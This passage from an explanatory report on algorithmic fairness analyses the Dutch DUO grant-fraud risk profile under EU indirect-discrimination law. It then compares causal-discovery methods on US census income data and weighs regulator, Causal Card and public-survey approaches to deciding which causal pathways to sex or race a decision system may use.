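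| Visited during pilots, 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | Similar terms, if they come forward |

The government expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the evidence against them was also unlawful.

### Justifying each factor

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers education and social benefits as well as jobs. It defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is objectively justified. To be justified, the rule must pursue a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the aim.

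Preventing grant fraud is clearly a legitimate aim. The evidence on the three main factors is much more mixed:

| Factor that raised the score | Did it disadvantage students with a non-European background? | Did it predict misuse in random checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational education | Yes. They made up 63% of students at the lowest levels and 13% at research universities | Some difference in 2014, none in 2017 |
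| Living near parents | Yes. They made up over 40% of students within a kilometre and 11% of those more than 50 km away | At some distances, and only in higher education |
| Being younger | No. They were older on average | No |

The minister concluded that education was neither suitable nor necessary. This is fair in the sense that DUO hadn't proved its case, but the random checks don't show that education is useless for predicting misuse. They covered 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 and found misuse in fewer than 4% of cases, so each sample contained only about a dozen students who broke the rules. The 2017 sample also included only vocational students, so it could be used to compare vocational levels with each other but not with universities.

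Distance is the factor easiest to defend as suitable, but DUO used it badly. Distance predicted misuse only among students in higher education, most of whom lost the grant when the government replaced it with loans in 2015. For the next eight years, DUO applied the factor mainly to vocational students, without evidence that it predicted misuse among them. DUO considered changing the profile in 2015 and decided not to.

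DUO also counted distance twice, once in the formula and again in the instructions to staff. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a visit. Even if the formula weighted distance correctly, staff then more than doubled its effect, which is hard to call proportionate.

Age differed from the other factors in that it had no proven link with misuse but lowered the scores of students with a non-European background. A claim of ethnic discrimination against this factor alone would therefore fail at the first step. If DUO had removed only age, the formula would have been better justified, but the ethnic gap in scores would have widened.

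### Who has to prove what

Under the directive, a claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. The burden then moves to the defendant, who must prove that there was none. For a neutral rule, the defendant must either disprove the disadvantage or prove every part of the justification, including necessity.

A rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. European law therefore requires the defendant to show, as part of its defence, that no such alternative exists, whereas US law requires the worker to prove at a third step that one does. In practice, European claimants usually suggest some alternatives, but the defendant loses if the evidence is too weak to rule them out.

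The obvious alternative for DUO was to check students at random, as it has done since 2023. DUO could fairly say that random checks find misuse less often. In 2014, its selection process found misuse in 38.9% of the students checked, compared with 3.6% for random checks. At those rates, finding 100 students who misused the grant would take about 260 targeted checks or 2,800 random ones.

But those figures cover the whole process, including the staff's research into each address, and don't show that the education weights helped. A fairer comparison would be with the same process without the education weights, or with one that used distance only where it predicts misuse. Nobody seems to have measured how many cases such a process would find. Under the US test, the lack of this evidence could defeat a claimant's case at the third step, while under the European test it counts against DUO.

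European courts can also shift the burden of proof to the defendant when a claimant can't tell which part of a process caused a disparity. In Danfoss (1989), a Danish company's pay system was so opaque that employees couldn't work out why women earned less on average. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the employer had to prove its pay practice wasn't discriminatory. A European claimant facing software like Workday's could rely on this ruling instead of having to show that the software's elements can't be separated.

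Claimants still need some facts to start with. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses a method that searches for bias in DUO's profile without data on demographic groups. The method could help a claimant find a pattern worth investigating, but connecting that pattern with ethnic origin requires data on origin. In this case, obtaining that data took almost a year, even with the government's cooperation.

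The first step could also be harder than the Dutch case suggests. In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't ethnic discrimination, partly because people born outside a country don't form one ethnic group. "Non-European migration background" is a similarly broad category. A defendant less willing to concede than the Dutch government might demand separate figures for, say, students of Moroccan origin.

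### How causal evidence could help or hinder

Claimants can show the disadvantage without explaining its cause, as with the diploma rule in Griggs. The statistics office supplied figures on origin for all 180 combinations of education, age and distance. With these figures and the scoring table, an expert could set every education weight to 1, recalculate the main part of the scores and see how much the gap narrows.

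A more ambitious causal analysis could separate the effect of the formula from that of the staff's decisions, and the effect of the staff's instructions from that of any reaction to names. That would help a court decide which part of the process DUO has to justify, and it would help DUO if a single, easily defended instruction caused most of the disparity.

But the choice of controls can determine the result, as with Harvard's personal rating. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on a protected attribute after accounting for features relevant to the task. If an expert for DUO treated education, age and distance as relevant, the test would show little or no dependence on background, since students who match on all three get almost the same score.

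Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, want experts to help sort mediators into "explaining" variables and proxies. One explaining variable is enough to justify a whole chain of mediators, like a resolving variable in the Berkeley case, which makes their test much more lenient than the European one. An expert might reasonably call distance an explaining variable, but DUO would still have to defend how many points it gave for distance, which students it gave them to, and why staff counted distance again.

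Binkyte and colleagues also describe a worrying habit in court cases about software. Judges ask whether a human would have made the same decision without the software, rather than whether the result would have been different without the disputed factor. That approach could help DUO, because its staff had instructions to pick students living near their parents, so many of the same students might have received a visit without the formula. DUO could then use the bias in either stage of the process to excuse the bias in the other.

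Evidence is also hard to get. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let victims demand some documents from a defendant, but Binkyte and colleagues point out that these concerned compliance with technical duties, not how the system works. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When a factor can't be separated from the protected attribute

All of this assumes that the discrimination is indirect. European law allows no general justification for direct discrimination, only a few narrow exceptions, so a defendant whose rule discriminates directly usually loses, however well the rule works.

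A rule can discriminate directly without mentioning the protected attribute. In Dekker (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer wouldn't cover her leave. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. In Hay (2013), a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married, when same-sex couples couldn't marry. The Court held that this was direct discrimination based on sexual orientation.

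In these cases, the group disadvantaged by the rule and the protected group overlapped completely in only one direction. The training centre's rule affected only women, but most women weren't pregnant and so weren't affected. The bank denied benefits to every employee in a same-sex couple, but also to unmarried heterosexual employees.

On a causal graph, pregnancy is a mediator between sex and the hiring decision, so European law prohibits as direct discrimination a pathway that an analyst would call indirect. An analyst also couldn't separate the effects of sex and pregnancy in the data, because there are no pregnant men to compare with pregnant women. Unlike the US and actuarial definitions of a proxy, the European rule doesn't depend on why the factor is useful to the employer.

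DUO's factors are not close to inseparable from migration background. Over a third of students at the lowest vocational levels had no non-European background, and many students with a non-European background were at universities. Combining factors makes little difference. Among students aged 23 or 24 at those levels, 66% had a non-European background.

A separable factor can still lead to direct discrimination if the defendant chose it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. In CHEZ (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere, saying it wanted to stop tampering. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether the company was acting on stereotypes about Roma, even though the rule affected every resident and the woman who complained wasn't Roma. This ruling would have been the relevant precedent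 if DUO's staff had targeted crowded family homes because they associated them with migrants.

Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also argues that the profile discriminates by socio-economic status. This objection would apply even if vocational colleges and universities had the same ethnic mix. But the EU's equality directives don't cover socio-economic status, so a claimant would have to rely on other laws.

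After a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, DUO checked its profile for direct discrimination and found none. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had also checked for indirect discrimination. Loof discusses the two affairs together in *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’*.

Software that draws on hundreds of inputs could come much closer to direct discrimination than DUO did. Suppose a model combines students' postcodes, schools and phone contracts to single out a group in which 97% have the same ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has ruled on factors that overlap completely with a protected attribute in one direction, but has set no percentage at which a near-complete overlap becomes direct discrimination. The agency could try to justify the combination by showing that it predicts fraud only if the court hearing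 the case treated it as merely correlated with ethnic origin, rather than inseparable from it.

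## Census income data: what to do when analysts draw different graphs

An expert could trace each factor through DUO's scoring formula because DUO had written it down. There is no written formula for how sex or race affects what people earn, so analysts who want a causal graph have to work one out from data and background knowledge. Many of them practise on the UCI Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that gives people's age, sex, race, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser, like Chiappa and Gillam, used these data to compute path-specific effects, but they started with a graph they already had.

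### Three methods, three graphs

Zanna and colleagues ran three standard methods for learning a causal graph, PC, GES and FCI, on the same census variables. PC produced a dense graph, with a direct arrow from sex to income and several longer pathways through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES produced a much sparser graph, with a direct pathway from sex to income but no directed pathway from race. FCI left most relationships unresolved. In its graph, of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a pathway to income in which every arrow had a definite direction.

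An auditor who ran only GES might report that race doesn't affect income, when the auditor had found only that one method drew no pathway from race using these variables. With PC alone, the auditor would have a list of pathways that start at sex and would have to permit or bar each one. With FCI alone, the auditor could say almost nothing about either attribute.

PC starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes the connection between two variables if they are unrelated among people who match on some of the others. For example, if men and women with the same hours and kind of job earned the same, PC would remove the direct connection between sex and income. Next it looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the arrows. Suppose age and sex are unrelated overall, but among people with the same income, the women tend to be older. That would happen if being older and being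 a man both raised income, so PC would point both arrows at income. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong test can affect the whole graph.

PC also assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. But the census doesn't record ambition or health, either of which could make someone both work longer and earn more. FCI works much like PC but allows for hidden causes, so it leaves a connection unresolved if a hidden cause could explain it. This seems appropriate here, since the data also omit discrimination by employers, inherited wealth and unequal access to education.

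GES compares whole graphs instead of testing one connection at a time. It scores each graph on how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and looks for the best score. This penalty can be stricter than PC's tests. Suppose an arrow improves the fit by 8 on the usual statistical scale. A test at the 1% level would keep the arrow because the threshold is 6.6, but a common penalty for a dataset of 48,842 people would exclude it because the threshold is 10.8. An arrow from race also carries a larger penalty than one from sex, because the data has five racial groups but only two sexes. This may be why GES kept a pathway from sex and not from race.

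Even a single method may leave several graphs possible. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026), GES left the direction of two arrows open, so up to four graphs fitted the Adult data equally well. An arrow also doesn't show how large an effect is. Zhang, Wu and Wu's *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) used PC on the Adult data and estimated that sex changed the chance of a high income by 2.5 percentage points directly and 17.5 points through marital status. Using a threshold of 5 points, they concluded that there was indirect but not direct discrimination.

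Even if all the methods had agreed, they could all have been wrong. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes's *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (2019) cautions that stable output isn't necessarily correct. Reporting results for many graphs is more honest. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resample the data, collect the graphs that fit both the data and the analyst's background knowledge, and measure how much the fairness results vary. But they assume there are no hidden variables, so the range they report may be too narrow.

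Background knowledge can rule out some graphs, since a person's income can't change their sex at birth. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019) sorts the Adult variables into tiers before running PC, with sex and age at the top, education, marital status and hours in the middle, and income at the bottom. No arrow can point from a lower tier to a higher one. This restriction is reasonable for sex but debatable for hours, because higher pay may lead someone to work longer. Hours and income could each affect the other, but Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that causal graphs of this kind can't contain feedback loops.

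### Two observers of the same loan applicants

A disagreement over one arrow can change who gets a loan. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, built two computer models of credit officers from data on 700 German loan applicants and had them judge 300 others. Both models used the same causal graph, except that one had an arrow from sex straight to credit risk and the other didn't. Each approved anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk:

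| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Gap in approvals | 59 points in men's favour | 17 points in men's favour |
| Gap between setting everyone's sex to female and to male | 45 points in men's favour | 10 points in women's favour |
| Ranking accuracy (0.5 is guessing) | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The two models produced different decisions for 65 of the 300 applicants. In the model with the arrow, changing everyone from male to female would greatly reduce approvals, but in the other it would slightly increase them. When Álvarez also took account of each applicant's individual circumstances, the gaps shrank, but the first model still favoured men by 15 points and the second still favoured women by 4.

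The models are almost equally accurate, so the applicants' records are little help in choosing between them. The estimated direct effect of being a man is to multiply the odds of being a good risk by about 1.5, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a doubling, so an officer could reasonably draw the arrow or leave it out.

As in Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example, the cut-off made a small disagreement look large. The models' predictions differed by only about 5 percentage points when everyone's sex was set to female, and by about 3 when it was set to male. The models were also barely better than guessing, and the variable for sex comes from a field that mixes sex with marital status. The experiment shows that one arrow in the graph can matter this much, but it doesn't show that one usually does.

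### What better data can settle

More evidence could reduce the disagreement between the two credit officers. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around the direct effect, and records of what people did over time would help analysts work out which way the arrows should point. Suppose one town introduces free childcare and mothers there go from 28 hours of paid work a week to 34, while neither childcare nor mothers' hours change in a similar town nearby. That would be good evidence that a lack of childcare had been keeping mothers' hours down.

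This could also change someone's mind about whether to permit the pathway from sex through working hours. A person who permits differences that people freely choose would have to bar at least part of it. But a lender who thinks the causes of an applicant's short hours are none of its business would have no reason to change its view, because the evidence only helps people apply a rule they already hold.

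Showing that discrimination did not create a pathway is also not enough to justify using it. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers a court that decides cases partly on defendants' income. If racial discrimination in hiring caused income differences, the pathway from race through income to the verdict would be objectionable. But convicting people partly because they were poor would still seem unfair even if nobody had discriminated.

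Lam argues that political beliefs also shape the graphs. People on the left more often attribute group disparities to outside circumstances, and people on the right to behaviour or personal traits. Someone other than the analysts therefore has to decide. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) suggest asking policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public, but don't say whose view should prevail if these groups disagree.

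### A regulator's list of permitted variables

In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give the decision to a regulator. A bank that wants to use salary, which correlates with sex, must ask the regulator for permission and show a business necessity. It might present data showing that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. The bank must also disclose its inputs and how it calculates them, and let the regulator run the software.

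The regulator then changes each applicant's sex while holding the permitted variables at their actual values. The decision must stay the same for every applicant tested, so a gain for one person can't offset a loss for another. The regulator also checks that the other inputs reveal nothing about sex beyond what the permitted variables already reveal. It has to check how the bank calculates the permitted variables too, because a bank could secretly set the last digit of each salary to 0 for men and 1 for women.

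The main advantage of this proposal is that the regulator doesn't need a causal graph of society. It only has to know how the bank's software responds to its inputs, which it can test. The regulator also makes its choice before anyone applies for a loan, and people who object to the list can challenge it in court.

But, as with resolving variables in the Berkeley case, permitting salary lets the bank use a salary that an earlier employer kept low because of the applicant's sex. Permitting a variable can also make software fail the test even though its decisions haven't changed. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high salary or a low score for impulsiveness. In its data, all the women have low salaries and low impulsiveness, and all the men are high on both, so everybody gets a loan. If the regulator permits salary, its test keeps a woman's low salary but gives her a man's impulsiveness,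 and the software rejects her. If salary weren't permitted, the test would give her a man's salary too, and the software would approve her because the two effects of sex cancel out.

Chockler and Halpern borrow the regulator's test from disparate impact law and acknowledge that people dispute what it requires. A new government could also replace the test, as the CFPB did with its effects test.

### Recording the evidence before acting on it

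Zanna and colleagues are more concerned that an institution will present its own choice as a finding. They propose attaching a document called a Causal Card to any causal claim about fairness. The analyst records the claim, the graphs considered, the important assumptions and omissions, and whether the result holds up under plausible alternatives. The analyst then marks the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The institution records its decision separately.

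For the census data, they conclude that nobody should use one method's graph to claim that a discriminatory pathway exists or that none does. A critic who reads the card can see which assumption to attack, and a manager can't say that the analysis made the decision. But the card doesn't specify who should decide or which alternative graphs are plausible enough to count, and nobody has yet tested whether managers would take notice of it.

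Zanna and colleagues note that institutions may also exploit uncertainty, playing it down when they want to approve a system and emphasising it when they want to put off fixing one. In court, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A Causal Card would be more useful if a law or regulator had likewise decided which side loses when the analyst marks a claim as unresolved.

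An evidence threshold is one way to reach a verdict when analysts disagree about the graph. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution publish its graph, with permitted and barred pathways marked, before it uses the software. An auditor then estimates the share of people whose decision would change if a change in their protected attribute took effect only through the barred pathways. The system fails if that share is above 5%. A digital signature prevents the institution from quietly changing its graph after a complaint.

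However, the institution can pass by publishing the wrong graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş used invented loan applicants to test software with a built-in direct penalty for sex, and the measured share of affected decisions was 43%. When they left the direct arrow out of the graph, the share fell to 1.2%, although the software was just as discriminatory. An institution that declared every pathway permitted would score zero. The 5% threshold is also hard to defend for a large lender, since it would allow up to 50,000 affected decisions per million.

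Two experts drew and labelled the graph independently. They scored 0.81 for agreement on which arrows to include and 0.74 on which to permit, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is fairly good, but two experts in the same field may share assumptions that borrowers would question.

### Asking the public and the people affected

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether judges deciding on bail could fairly use ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. These are some of the answers from the 196 people they recruited through an online work platform:

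| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

People broadly agreed only about current charges and the defendant's own criminal history. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked about eight properties of each item, such as whether it is relevant, whether people can change it by choice, and whether it causes people to break their bail conditions. A simple formula based on these answers correctly predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments. People mostly seemed to reason alike but disagree about the items' properties, especially the causal ones. The researchers therefore hope that better data on causes could produce more agreement.

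This is a reasonable hope for some features, but relevance was by far the strongest predictor of people's judgments, and calling something relevant to a decision is already close to saying that a judge may fairly use it. Whether membership of a protected group causes a feature had no clear link with those judgments once the formula included the other properties. Causal fairness methods begin with that question, so a survey about features can't simply replace a decision about pathways.

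Survey results also depend on who answers. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues later surveyed 329 people for *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). They found that very conservative respondents rated features about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than very liberal respondents did, although both groups ranked the features in much the same order. Self-interest also affects people's answers. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports that getting a good result from an algorithm raised people's opinion of its fairness more than hearing that it was strongly biased against some groups lowered it.

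A majority may also permit a pathway that harms a minority, which is partly why discrimination law exists. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) likewise warns that votes on features can carry hidden prejudice. Sometimes the public is as strict as the law. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), only 6% of participants wanted risk scores to use race, though 17.5% wanted them to use sex. But the public may not be as strict about a less familiar feature, such as an employment gap.

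People who have been through a decision process may judge it differently. In the later survey, respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than others did. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues want people with such experience on oversight boards, but fewer than 15% of their respondents had it, even though the researchers had sought out people who had been to prison or served on a jury.

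Affected people can also improve the graph. A mother might know that her employer stopped offering her extra shifts after she had a child, which no census variable records. But people in the same group can disagree. For example, one woman may value short hours while another is trying to get longer ones. An institution can also listen and change nothing, so participants need some power over the result, such as a right to make it reconsider a permitted pathway.

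### Working hours under two of the proposals

Whether an AI system may use the pathway from sex through working hours to income depends heavily on the procedure for deciding. Suppose a lender sends credit offers to people it predicts earn more than $50,000, and wants to use their weekly working hours in the prediction. Women work shorter hours on average, so fewer of them would get an offer.

Under Chockler and Halpern's proposal, the lender asks the regulator to let its software use working hours, and shows that the software's predictions are much worse without them. The regulator agrees, then tests the software by changing each person's sex while keeping their hours the same. If no decision changes and no other input reveals sex, the lender passes, and neither side has to explain why women work shorter hours.

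With a Causal Card, the lender's analyst starts from a claim, such as that women get fewer offers because sex affects hours and hours affect income. PC's graph supports the claim but FCI's doesn't, so the analyst marks it unresolved and notes that the data omit childcare and employers' decisions about shifts. The lender may still use hours, but it can't give the graph as its reason.

New information can change one answer without changing the other:

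| Situation | Regulator's list | Causal Card |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Permitted | Unresolved |
| Good studies show that sex affects hours and hours affect income | Permitted | Stable |
| The lender gains a way to check people's actual income | Barred | Unresolved |

The studies support the analyst's claim but don't affect the regulator's decision, which depended on how well hours predict income. A lender that knows actual incomes doesn't have to guess them from hours, but knowing them doesn't help explain why women work fewer hours.

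However, barring hours may achieve little. The lender will now ask the regulator to permit income, and it has an even stronger case for that. A woman who earns less because she works 30 hours a week will still get no offer, so sex will still affect the decision through working hours.
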